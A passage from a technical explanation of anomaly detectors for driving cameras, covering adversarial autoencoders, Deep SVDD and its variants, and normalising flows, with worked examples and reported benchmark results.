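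An AAE can therefore store more detail in its codes. If its encoder is deterministic, it also avoids the failure in which a VAE's encoder outputs the prior for every input. A deterministic encoder that ignored its input would always produce the same code, which the discriminator would easily recognise. However, neither property makes anomalies harder to reconstruct.

Hoffman and Johnson measured both terms for VAEs trained on 60,000 handwritten digits:

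| Numbers in the code | Average KL (nats) | Mutual information | Pooled codes to prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

Mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 60{,}000 \approx 11.0$ here, so in the two larger models almost every digit had its own region of the code space. But their pooled codes were far from the prior.

Makhzani and colleagues plotted two-number codes of held-out digits and found empty patches, or "holes", in the VAE's plot but none in the AAE's. *Bayesian Inversion Beyond the Generator's Range* (2026) still cites this as an advantage of AAEs. But the codes of the two-number VAE in the table are only 0.21 nats from the prior. The mismatch becomes large with codes of 10 or 20 numbers, where a plot cannot show whether an AAE has filled the space. Hoffman and Johnson also doubt that an adversary is necessary,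 and suggest giving the VAE a more flexible prior instead.

The discriminator also changes how training measures the distance to the prior. With the best possible discriminator, the encoder minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Generative Models for Parameter Space Reduction applied to Reduced Order Modelling* (2025) describes as the AAE's substitute for the KL divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, however far apart the two distributions are.

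AAE training never evaluates $p(z)$, so the prior can be any distribution that can be sampled. Makhzani and colleagues, for example, used a spiral "Swiss roll". This freedom is of limited use in a detector, because scoring a code by its density requires a formula for $p(z)$.

### How training fails

Adversarial training is less stable than VAE training. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), a particle-physics paper, says that several detectors of this kind are hard to train because of the alternating updates.

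Training can fail if the discriminator becomes accurate before the encoder has moved its codes close to the prior. Suppose $d(z) = 0.01$ for a typical code. A small increase in the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, then lowers $\ln(1 - d(z))$ by only 0.01 times that increase, so the encoder learns little from the discriminator. A common remedy is to minimise $-\ln d(z)$ instead, which falls by 0.99 times the increase. When this failure occurs, the discriminator loss drops close to zero and stays there while the reconstructions keep improving. The model then behaves like a plain autoencoder. Its reconstruction error may still be useful, but the density of its codes under the prior is a poor anomaly score.

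Codes that are too long can cause the same problem. If inputs vary in only a few independent ways, fixed codes lie on a thin sheet in the code space, while draws from the prior fill the whole space, so a good discriminator can always separate the two. Makhzani and colleagues recommend codes of 5 to 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 10 to 20 for faces or house numbers. For sizes such as 1,000, they recommend random codes, so an AAE with the 1,024-number code of the 2020 driving test would need them. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer across a batch, was crucial for house numbers and for clustering digits but did not help in another digit experiment.

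The other failure is that the codes cover only part of the prior. Suppose normal inputs fill only the positive half of a one-dimensional normal distribution. The best discriminator outputs

$$d(z) = \frac{p(z)}{p(z) + q(z)},$$

which is 1/3 in the positive half, where $q$ is twice $p$, and 1 in the empty half. Its loss settles at about 0.95 instead of 1.39. The codes have a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.36, where the prior has 0 and 1.

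Engineers can compute these two statistics for each code number on held-out normal data. The statistics can miss a hole in the middle of the distribution, so decoding random draws from the prior is also worthwhile. A draw from a hole often decodes to an image unlike any normal input.

### Scoring the copy, the code and the discriminator's output

An AAE's reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score, as it does for a VAE, and has the same weaknesses. The negative log density of the AAE's code under the prior is another score. For a standard normal prior, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ plus a constant, so the score depends only on the code's distance from the origin.

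This score is reliable only if the normal codes follow the prior. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) explains that in a VAE, an anomaly's code can fall in a hole, where the prior density is high but no normal input has a code. It suggests estimating the density of the training codes after training and using that estimate as the score. This also works for an AAE.

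*Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl, 2019) compared the two scores on pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as normal and pullovers as anomalies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal images passed, was 0.72 with reconstruction error and 0.73 with code density. Raising an alarm when either score was unusual gave 0.80, so the two scores evidently caught different pullovers.

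The thresholds flag the 10% of training images with the highest error and the 10% with the lowest density. Together they flag between 10% and 20% of the training images by design, which would be far too many false alarms for a car's camera.

The discriminator is trained without anomalies, so its output may not work as a third anomaly score. In the half-filled example, its output is highest where no normal codes occur, so treating low outputs as anomalous would rate codes there as the most normal. If the codes match the prior perfectly, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and so cannot separate anomalies from normal inputs.

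The discriminator's output can still be useful. In *Radiation Anomaly Detection Using an Adversarial Autoencoder*, Sayre, Larson and colleagues trained an AAE on background radiation and moved a caesium source away from the detector in steps. Both the reconstruction error and the discriminator's estimate that radiation was present fell with distance. The discriminator rarely gave a false alarm when no source was nearby, so they recommend using the two outputs together.

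Sayre and colleagues also compared the AAE with six classifiers trained to recognise cobalt-60, using an F-score that weights recall more heavily than precision. The best classifier scored 0.98 on cobalt, and the AAE scored 0.93. On manganese and caesium, which the classifiers had not seen, the AAE scored 0.80 and 0.84, and the best classifier scored 0.75 and 0.81. But the AAE flagged 12.3% of background readings, compared with at most 1% for any classifier. With one reading every five seconds, that is a false alarm about every 41 seconds. Sayre and colleagues attribute the false alarms to too little background data and note that averaging readings over time helps.

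### The density along and off the learned surface

In *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018) combined the code and the reconstruction error in one density instead of setting two thresholds. They treat the images that the decoder can produce as a curved surface in the space of possible images. If an image has $m$ pixels and its code has $n$ numbers, the surface has $n$ dimensions in an $m$-dimensional space. A normal image is a point on this surface plus some noise.

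To score an image $x$, the detector encodes it as a code $z$ and decodes $z$ to a nearby point $\hat{x}$ on the surface. It then computes the Jacobian matrix, which describes how $\hat{x}$ responds to small changes in each code number. The columns of this matrix span the plane tangent to the surface at $\hat{x}$. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gives $n$ perpendicular directions in this plane and the factors $s_1, \dots, s_n$ by which the decoder stretches the code space along them.

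Pidhorskyi and colleagues assume that an image's position along the surface is independent of the noise that pushes it off, so the density is a product:

$$p(x) \approx \underbrace{\frac{p_Z(z)}{s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n}}_{\text{along the surface}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\Gamma(k/2)}{2\pi^{k/2}\, r^{\,k-1}}\; p_R(r)}_{\text{off the surface}}, \qquad k = m - n.$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the surface, essentially the square root of the reconstruction error. $p_R$ is a histogram of this distance for training images, and $p_Z$ is a density fitted to the training codes, so the method does not depend on a perfect match with the prior. The fraction with the gamma function spreads the probability evenly over all directions away from the surface. (The paper prints the power of $r$ as $k$, but the surface area of a sphere gives $k - 1$.)

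For example, take a two-pixel image and a one-number code, with the decoder $\hat{x} = (3z, 4z)$, whose outputs lie on a line. The input (2.2, 4.6) has the code 1 and the copy (3, 4), and is at distance $r = 1$ from the line. The standard normal density at this code is 0.242. Since the decoder stretches the code by a factor of 5, the density along the line is a fifth of that, 0.048. If the histogram gives $p_R(1) = 0.4$, each side of the line gets half, 0.2, so the total density is $0.048 \times 0.2 \approx 0.01$.

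In a real image, the off-surface part affects the density far more. With 784 pixels and 16 code numbers, $k$ is 768, and the power of $r$ alone lowers the log density by about 530 nats when $r$ doubles. The same term raises the density of foreign images that the decoder reconstructs unusually well, and only the histogram can counteract this.

Pidhorskyi and colleagues added a second discriminator to make the decoder's images sharper. This discriminator learns to distinguish real training images from images decoded from random draws, and the decoder learns to make them indistinguishable. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. Scoring took about 24 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a camera recording 20 images a second. Most of that time was spent computing the Jacobian. However, the images were small, and computing the Jacobian numerically requires running the decoder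 at least once for each number in the code, so scoring would be far slower with a code of 1,024 numbers.

They trained on one digit at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. The table gives the range of AUROCs across test sets containing 10% to 50% anomalies.

| Model | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.93–0.94 |
| VAE | Combined density | 0.95–0.96 |
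| AAE without the image discriminator | Combined density | 0.95–0.96 |
| AAE with the image discriminator | Combined density | 0.98 |

The VAE and the standard AAE performed equally well when they used the same anomaly score. The final gain came from the discriminator on images, so these results give no reason to prefer an AAE for how it shapes its codes.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the full method reached an AUROC of 0.93. On Coil-100, photographs of objects from different angles, it reached 0.97 with one normal object and 0.92 with seven. A competing method reached 0.997 and 0.996 using a network pretrained on a large photo collection.

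On the CIFAR photographs, the AAE method had mixed results against ODIN, which uses the confidence of a classifier trained on labelled images. With the ten-class set as normal, the AAE method scored 0.90 on cropped images from TinyImageNet, against 0.99 for the better of two ODIN classifiers. With the hundred-class set as normal, it scored 0.98 on resized scenes from the LSUN dataset, against 0.92 for ODIN. The tests did not include the house numbers that density models had rated as more normal than CIFAR images, so it is unclear whether the combined density solves that problem.

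### When the training data contain anomalies

All these scores rely on clean training data, but an engineer can easily miss a few foggy images in a large driving set. To show the effect, Beggel and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on images of the digit 0 with 5% of 2s mixed in. At first the network got better at copying the zeros faster than the twos, because there were many more zeros. Once the zeros' errors were small, the larger errors of the twos dominated the weight updates. After more than 4,000 passes through the data, the network copied both digits about equally well. Stopping earlier did not solve the problem, because the copies of the zeros were not yet accurate.

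Their remedy uses the AAE's codes to find suspicious training images, in three phases:

1. They train the AAE on everything for 500 passes.
2. They fit a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the codes, and remove the roughly 2% of images outside it. They then train for another 100 passes, and repeat the whole phase ten times.
3. They train again with negative weights on the removed images that the network copies worst, which pushes their errors up. The other removed images have no influence.

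The table shows balanced accuracy on test images, where the anomalies are of the same type as those in the training data.

| Normal / anomaly | Anomalies in training | Plain autoencoder | AAE | AAE with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 / digit 2 | 1% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Digit 0 / digit 2 | 0.1% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| T-shirt / boot | 1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| T-shirt / boot | 0.1% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
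| T-shirt / pullover | 1% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| T-shirt / pullover | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

At 5% contamination, Beggel and colleagues report that refinement improves on the plain AAE by more than 20% in general and by 30% for pullovers. On types of anomaly absent from the training data, refinement performed about as well as the plain AAE or slightly better.

Contamination probably did not limit the plain autoencoder's performance, which was no better with about six anomalies in the training set than with about sixty. In the 5% experiment, longer training made it flag nearly every normal test image. Since the threshold was based on training errors, this suggests that the network reconstructed its training images much better than new ones. The plain autoencoder also used a 32-dimensional code, while the AAE used a two-dimensional one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect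 of the discriminator.

Comparing the AAE with and without refinement is fairer because the network is the same. But the pullover score rose by 0.09 even though there were only about six anomalies to remove. Ten rounds of removing 2% can discard up to 18% of the training set, and with so few anomalies, nearly all the discarded examples are normal. Some of the benefit may come from training on more typical T-shirts. In a driving dataset, the same procedure could remove rare but legitimate conditions and cause false alarms when those conditions occur.

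### Artificial anomalies for a second detector

*Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection* (Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) uses an AAE to generate anomalies rather than to score inputs directly. The codes of normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so codes drawn from a wider one should mostly decode to abnormal inputs. A second network, the alarm network, learns to distinguish normal from abnormal inputs using the activations of the decoder's hidden layers, so it does not depend on reconstruction error.

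In the simple version, the artificial codes come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. When codes have 16 numbers, only about 2% of the artificial ones fall within the radius that contains 95% of normal codes. With two numbers, about 53% do, so many of the artificial anomalies would look normal. The simple version still reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.86 on the two datasets with two-number codes.

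The full version, DA³D, replaces the random draws with a generator network. One part of the generator's objective rewards codes that the alarm network classifies as normal, which makes the anomalies more subtle. The other part comes from a critic network and keeps the codes within the wider distribution but away from the codes of real training data.

On ten datasets, including network traffic, card fraud and images, DA³D had a mean AUROC of 0.81. The simple version had 0.79, the best competing method 0.74 and Deep SVDD 0.70. An earlier version of the alarm network, trained with random noise added as inputs rather than codes, also had 0.70. Most of the improvement over this earlier version came from sampling in the AAE's code space, and the generator added 0.02. The generator helped most on digits, where it raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.67, but GANomaly, another adversarially trained detector,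 scored 0.79 there.

With 1% of anomalies in the training data, both versions fell to 0.74, close to GANomaly's 0.72. The decline was steepest on clothing images, from 0.90 to 0.74 for DA³D. Schulze and colleagues suggest that hidden anomalies that resembled normal clothes were encoded among the normal samples, so the generator avoided the region it should have explored. They also found that the adversarial methods' results varied more between training runs, so an engineer should train such a detector several times before trusting its score.

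### Recent detectors

Newer detectors tend to combine the AAE with other techniques. The survey *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes an AAE for network intrusion that several organisations can train without sharing their data. It also covers a detector that monitors sensor readings over time and adds contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. *GRD-Net* (2026) builds on GANomaly, whose discriminator takes images rather than codes as input. This fits the result of Pidhorskyi and colleagues, who gained most from a discriminator on images.

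Evidence from driving is still limited. *Assured Autonomy in Cyber Physical Systems Using Adversarial Autoencoders*, a set of slides by Potteiger, Cai and Koutsoukos, shows an AAE monitoring simulated driving by day and by night but gives no error rates. The slides list real car images and repeatability on several datasets as future work.

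## Training and scoring with deep support vector data description

Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) uses a neural network to map each input to a point, and scores the input by that point's distance from a fixed centre. It builds on *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004), a method without neural networks that finds the smallest sphere containing most of the normal data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly.

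### The smallest enclosing sphere

If the sphere had to contain every training example, one bad example could make it huge. Support vector data description (SVDD) therefore lets examples lie outside at a price. It chooses the centre $c$, the radius $R$ and an excess $\xi_i$ for each of the $n$ training examples to minimise

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \phi(x_i) - c\rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0.$$

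Here $\phi$ is a fixed transformation of the input, and $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for training examples outside the sphere. In the best solution, at most a fraction $\nu$ of the training examples lie outside the sphere, and at least a fraction $\nu$ lie outside it or on its surface. An engineer who expects 1% of the training images to be faulty can therefore set $\nu = 0.01$.

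A sphere around raw pixel values fits most data badly, so SVDD usually draws it in a space with many more dimensions. It does not need the coordinates in that space, because a kernel function $k(x, y)$ gives the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(y)$ directly. The common Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/h}$ with a chosen width $h$, is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. The centre is a weighted average of the transformed training examples, with weights $\alpha_i$, so the squared distance of a new input from it is

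$$k(x,x) - 2\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) + \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

With the Gaussian kernel, the first term is always 1 and the last term is the same for every input, so the score is low when the input resembles training examples with large weights.

Training needs the kernel value of every pair of examples. For 100,000 camera images that is 10 billion values, or 40 GB at four bytes each, and doubling the number of images quadruples both figures. Scoring needs only the support vectors, which are the examples on or outside the sphere, because all other examples have zero weight. But the support vectors make up at least a share $\nu$ of the data. With $\nu = 0.1$, the car would have to store at least 10,000 training images and compare each new image with all of them. The Gaussian kernel also compares images pixel by pixel, so it can still place a dog with a cat's fur close to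 the cat.

### The two Deep SVDD objectives

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the fixed transformation with a neural network $\phi(x; W)$, whose weights $W$ training can adjust. (Ruff also led the 2020 review that supplied the definition of an anomaly.) Their one-class objective is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2.$$

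The first term is the average squared distance of the training examples from the fixed centre $c$. The second is weight decay, which penalises large weights; $\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $\ell$. Ruff and colleagues set $\lambda$ to one millionth, so this term has little influence.

The soft-boundary objective keeps the sphere and its radius:

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big\{0,\ \lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 - R^2\big\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2.$$

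The first term rewards a small sphere. The second charges each example outside it for its excess squared distance, and examples inside cost nothing.

Suppose five images have squared distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and $\nu = 0.4$, so that $\nu n = 2$. Leaving weight decay aside, the soft-boundary objective is 20 for a sphere with $R^2 = 20$ and $1 + (1+2+3+19)/2 = 13.5$ for one with $R^2 = 1$. Its minimum is 12, the mean of the two largest squared distances, and is reached, for example, at $R^2 = 4$. In general, the objective at the best radius equals the mean squared distance of the furthest fraction $\nu$ of the examples. With $\nu = 1$, it becomes the one-class objective.

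The name "soft-boundary" is therefore misleading about contaminated training data. The soft boundary tolerates bad examples better than a sphere that must contain every training image, but not better than the one-class objective, which averages the squared distances from the center. With $\nu = 0.1$, a foggy image outside the sphere contributes a gradient ten times as large as it would under the one-class objective.

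### From autoencoder to anomaly score

Ruff and colleagues train and use the detector in five steps:

1. They train an ordinary autoencoder on the normal data.
2. They copy the encoder's weights into the network $\phi$ and drop the decoder.
3. They run training data through the network once and set the centre $c$ to the mean of the outputs.
4. They train the network on one of the two objectives, with the centre fixed.
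5. They score a new input by $s(x) = \lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$.

For example, if the centre is (3, 4) and the network maps an image to (3.5, 3), the score is $0.5^2 + 1^2 = 1.25$.

The first step teaches the network features that describe the data, which the Deep SVDD objective alone does not encourage it to learn. The third step sets the centre to the mean, so training starts close to its target. Other non-zero centres gave similar results, but training converged faster and more reliably with the mean.

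With the soft boundary, the fourth step alternates. The radius stays fixed for five passes through the data, and then a search finds the best radius for the current distances. With $\nu = 0.1$, this is roughly the distance that 90% of the training images do not exceed. Subtracting $R^2$ from the score makes it positive outside the sphere. (The paper subtracts $R$, although its score is a squared distance.)

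The networks were small. The one for handwritten digits had two convolutional layers and 32 outputs, and the one for the CIFAR photographs had three convolutional layers and 128 outputs. Pretraining took 350 passes through the data, and Deep SVDD training took another 250.

Ruff and colleagues tested the method on digits and photographs, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The one-class version had a slightly higher average AUROC than the soft-boundary version, 0.948 against 0.935 on digits and 0.648 against 0.633 on photographs. They suggest that this is because the training data contained no anomalies. But by the argument above, adding anomalies to the training data would not obviously help the soft-boundary version.

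Deep SVDD's advantage over the kernel method is less certain. When the same group compared the two again in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019), the kernel method scored higher. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Experiment | Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kernel SVDD | 0.913 | – | 0.648 |
| 2018 | One-class Deep SVDD | 0.948 | – | 0.648 |
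| 2019 | Kernel SVDD | 0.960 | 0.928 | 0.620 |
| 2019 | Deep SVDD, better version | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.609 |

The two papers prepared the images differently and tried different kernel settings. In both, the kernel method had an unfair advantage because its settings were chosen using part of the test set, which would not be possible in a real project. Still, the results give little reason to expect Deep SVDD to be more accurate than the kernel method on small images. The stronger argument for Deep SVDD is that it can train on large datasets and does not need to store them.

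A test on German stop signs was more relevant to driving. The training set had 780 signs, and the anomalies were 20 adversarial examples, images altered to fool a classifier. One-class Deep SVDD reached an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.79 for an autoencoder and 0.68 for kernel SVDD. The gap between the first two is smaller than their variation between training runs. The signs with the highest anomaly scores were either adversarial examples or ordinary signs that were badly cropped or photographed from an odd angle.

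### How the network can cheat

The one-class objective penalizes only the distance between the network's outputs and $c$, so a network that outputs $c$ for every input satisfies it perfectly but cannot distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

A bias term makes it easy for a network to output the center $c$ for every image. The last layer of a typical network computes $Wh + b$, where $h$ contains the features from the previous layer and $b$ is the bias, a learned constant. With $W = 0$ and $b = c$, the output is always $c$ and the loss is zero.

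If the biases are removed from all layers and the centre stays at (3, 4), zero weights give the output (0, 0). Every image then has a squared distance of $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$, the squared norm of the centre. Zero weights are no longer a good solution, because the network can reach a lower loss by using the image. They would again give zero loss if the centre were (0, 0). The centre must also stay fixed, because a trainable centre could move to the origin while the weights shrink to zero.

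A non-zero centre can still have individual coordinates close to zero, which the network can match by ignoring the input. An engineer can prevent this by setting those coordinates to values such as 0.1 or −0.1 before training.

Removing the biases does not stop the loss from falling for uninteresting reasons. Suppose training only multiplies the last layer's weights by a factor $a$. If the loss starts at $V$, it becomes

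$$a^2V + (1-a)^2\lVert c\rVert^2.$$

With $V = 10$ and $\lVert c\rVert^2 = 25$, the best factor is about 0.71, and the loss falls from 10 to 7.1 although the network has learned no new features.

A network can still have a bias after its explicit bias terms are removed. Ruff and colleagues use batch normalisation, which normally adds a learned shift to each feature, so an implementation has to switch the shift off. A constant part of the image can have the same effect. If the car's bonnet fills the bottom of every camera image, the features computed there hardly vary, and a fully connected last layer can use them as a bias. Cropping the bonnet out avoids this.

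### Which activation functions are safe

An activation function transforms the output of each unit in a network. Ruff and colleagues advise against activation functions with an upper or lower bound other than zero, because a unit can reach that bound for every input and so output a constant.

The sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1. If a feature varies between 0.5 and 2 across the training images and a sigmoid unit multiplies it by a weight of 20, the unit's input lies between 10 and 40, and its output lies between 0.99995 and 1 for every image. The next layer can multiply this near-constant output by any weight, and the product acts as a bias.

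The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has a lower bound, but a unit stuck at zero adds nothing to the next layer. The leaky ReLU, which Ruff and colleagues used, multiplies negative values by 0.1 and is unbounded.

The exponential linear unit (ELU) does not meet the rule. For negative inputs it computes $e^z - 1$, which approaches −1 as $z$ decreases. With a weight of −20 on the same feature, its output lies between −1 and −0.99995, so the next layer again has a constant to use as a bias. A collapsed solution therefore still exists after the bias terms are removed, although a network with ELUs will not necessarily collapse.

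The rule also permits at least one unsafe activation function, softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$. Softplus meets the rule because it has no upper bound and a lower bound of zero, but with zero weights it outputs $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for every input, which works as a bias. A safe activation must also return zero for an input of zero.

These restrictions are still in use. In *Neural quantum support vector data description for one-class classification*, Im, Oh and Park (2026) describe Deep SVDD with a fixed non-zero centre, no biases and unbounded activations.

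### Recognising a collapsed detector

In a network that can produce constants, collapse drives the training loss towards zero, and with the soft boundary the radius shrinks to zero too. Successful training also lowers the loss, so the loss curve alone cannot show whether the network has collapsed. In a network without biases, if the weights collapse to zero, the loss instead settles at $\lVert c\rVert^2$, and every image gets that score.

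The scores are more informative than the loss. An engineer can compare the scores of held-out normal images with those of images that should be strange to the network, such as random noise or a driving condition left out of training. If normal images score around 0.001 and the strange ones around 0.5, the small loss is harmless. If both score 0.001, the network has collapsed, and the AUROC will be close to 0.5. The variance of each output over the two sets combined also reveals partial collapse, in which some outputs have become constant and the rest still work.

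This check matters because a collapsed detector can seem to work well in a car. Its scores stay low in all conditions, so it raises no false alarms, and nobody notices the collapse until the detector misses an anomaly.

### Keeping the decoder

Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, prevent collapse without restricting the network. They keep the decoder during training and minimise the reconstruction error and the distance from the centre together:

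$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert z - c\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the latent code and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The same sum is the anomaly score. If every input had the same code, the decoder could produce only one image, and the reconstruction error would be large. The network can therefore have biases, and the centre can move. For each batch, 90% of the examples update the autoencoder while the centre stays fixed, and the rest update the centre.

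Since the two terms can differ greatly in size, Hojjati and Armanfard set $\gamma$ to the terms' average ratio in ten randomly initialised networks. This gave 0.28 for clothing images and 714 for tabular diabetes data. The table shows their average AUROCs. The plain autoencoder has the same architecture as DASVDD.

| Data | Deep SVDD | Plain autoencoder | DASVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.948 | 0.919 | 0.977 |
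| Clothing | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.926 |
| Photographs | 0.648 | 0.637 | 0.665 |

The comparison with the plain autoencoder is more informative than the one with Deep SVDD, because Deep SVDD used a different type of network. Deep SVDD's clothing result is also below the 0.892 that Ruff and colleagues obtained in 2019. Adding the distance term clearly helped on digits and clothing, but much less on photographs.

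The method's performance depends on $\gamma$. With ships as the normal class and $\gamma = 1000$, the AUROC fell sharply because the reconstruction error had almost no weight. Hojjati and Armanfard do not claim that their rule finds the best $\gamma$, and they show its effect on that one class only.

The network can also shrink the distance term without changing its reconstructions. If the encoder moves all codes halfway towards the centre and the decoder doubles its response to them, the reconstructions stay the same and the distance term falls to a quarter. In DASVDD's training curves, the distance term dominates for the first few iterations, and then the reconstruction error makes up almost the whole loss. DASVDD avoids collapse to a single point, but much of its score may come from reconstruction error, so it may share the weaknesses of other autoencoders that rely on this error. It also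 has to run the decoder on every image.

### A few labelled anomalies

Sometimes engineers do have a few examples of what the detector should catch. SVDD could already use them to tighten its sphere, and the 2019 paper by Ruff and colleagues extends Deep SVDD in the same way. The method, Deep SAD, uses $n$ unlabelled examples $x_i$ and $m$ labelled ones $\tilde{x}_j$, where the label $\tilde{y}_j$ is +1 for normal and −1 for anomalous:

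$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2 + \frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_j;W)-c\rVert^2\big)^{\tilde{y}_j} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert W^{\ell}\rVert_F^2.$$

The exponent −1 inverts an anomaly's squared distance. A labelled anomaly at squared distance 0.1 adds 10 to the second sum, and one at squared distance 2 adds only 0.5, so training pushes anomalies away from the centre. Subtracting the distance instead would reward pushing them away without limit, and training diverged when Ruff and colleagues tried it. The weight $\eta$ sets the influence of the labelled examples, and a value of 1 worked well.

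With enough labelled anomalies, collapse no longer gives a low loss, because mapping those anomalies to the centre makes the loss very large. Ruff and colleagues still left out the biases.

In the main test of Deep SAD, the labelled anomalies came from only one of the nine anomalous classes, but the test set included all nine. On the CIFAR photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.609 without labels to 0.726 when labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training data, or about 50 images, and to 0.779 at 5%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data scored 0.556 at 1% and 0.635 at 5%, so Deep SAD was much better at using a few known anomalies to detect unknown ones. The gain was smaller on clothing images, from 0.892 without labels to 0.900 with 1% labelled.

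Hidden anomalies in the unlabelled data remain a problem. With 5% of the training data labelled and anomalies making up 20% of the unlabelled images, the AUROC for photographs fell from 0.779 to 0.685. For clothing it fell from 0.905 to 0.748, below the 0.863 of kernel SVDD, which used no labels. Plain Deep SVDD fell further on clothing, from 0.892 to 0.693, and dropped to 0.863 even when only 1% of the images were hidden anomalies.

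The method was also poorly suited to small tables of measurements. On 452 heart recordings, Deep SAD scored 0.76, while kernel SVDD, with kernel settings again chosen on test data, scored 0.85.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, use labelled anomalies to create a gap instead. Normal examples should have a squared distance of at most $R^2$ and labelled anomalies one of at least $R^2 + \rho^2$. With $d_i$ for an example's distance from the centre, $n$ normal examples and $k$ anomalies, they minimise

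$$R^2 - v\rho^2 + \frac{1}{v_1 n}\sum_{\text{normal}}\max\{0,\,d_i^2 - R^2\} + \frac{1}{v_2 k}\sum_{\text{anomalous}}\max\{0,\,R^2+\rho^2-d_i^2\}$$

plus weight decay. The constants $v$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ control the balance between the terms. The alarm threshold lies halfway between the two spheres. If all normal examples collapse onto the centre, $R$ is zero but the threshold is not, and the detector can still separate them from the labelled anomalies.

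Their main theoretical result is that the network can learn the centre and radius as ordinary weights. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - R^2 = \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 + w^{\top}\phi(x) + b, \qquad w = -2c,\quad b = \lVert c\rVert^2 - R^2,$$

so $w$ and $b$ can be the weights and bias of a last layer. Yang and colleagues report better detection than several recent methods on images and tables.

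They argue that Deep SVDD loses accuracy because it only estimates the centre. This is doubtful, since the network can learn to map normal data to almost any fixed centre, and Ruff and colleagues found that the choice of centre made little difference. An inaccurate radius affects alarms but cannot change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The printed formula for the threshold also wrongly adds half the gap to $R^2$ instead of $R$. With radii of 2 and 3, the threshold should be 2.5, but the formula gives 4.5. The detector would then classify even a labelled anomaly on the outer sphere as normal.

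Labels help both methods most with anomalies that share features with the labelled ones.

### Deep SVDD as a normalising flow

The Deep SVDD loss does not require unlikely inputs to be far from the centre, and collapse is the extreme case of this problem. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* that the loss can be almost zero even when the ranking of inputs by distance from the centre is exactly backwards.

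Their construction assumes that normal data follow a standard normal distribution in 10 dimensions, so inputs become less likely with distance from the origin. A function maps an input at distance $r$ from the origin to a point at distance $1/(10r)$ from the centre. The average loss is only 0.00125. An ordinary input at distance 3 scores about 0.0011, and an extreme one at distance 30 scores a hundred times less. The proof does not show that training produces such functions, but in the group's experiments with artificial data in 2 to 128 dimensions, the distances learned by Deep SVDD did not follow the density either.

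Their solution is a normalising flow, an invertible network that transforms data into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Because the network is invertible, it gives an exact density, which depends on how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each input. In a uniformly scaling flow, this factor, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant $\det J$, is the same for all inputs. If the simple distribution is a Gaussian centred at $c$ with variance $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in each dimension, then

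$$-\ln p(x) = \lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - \ln|\det J| + \text{constant}.$$

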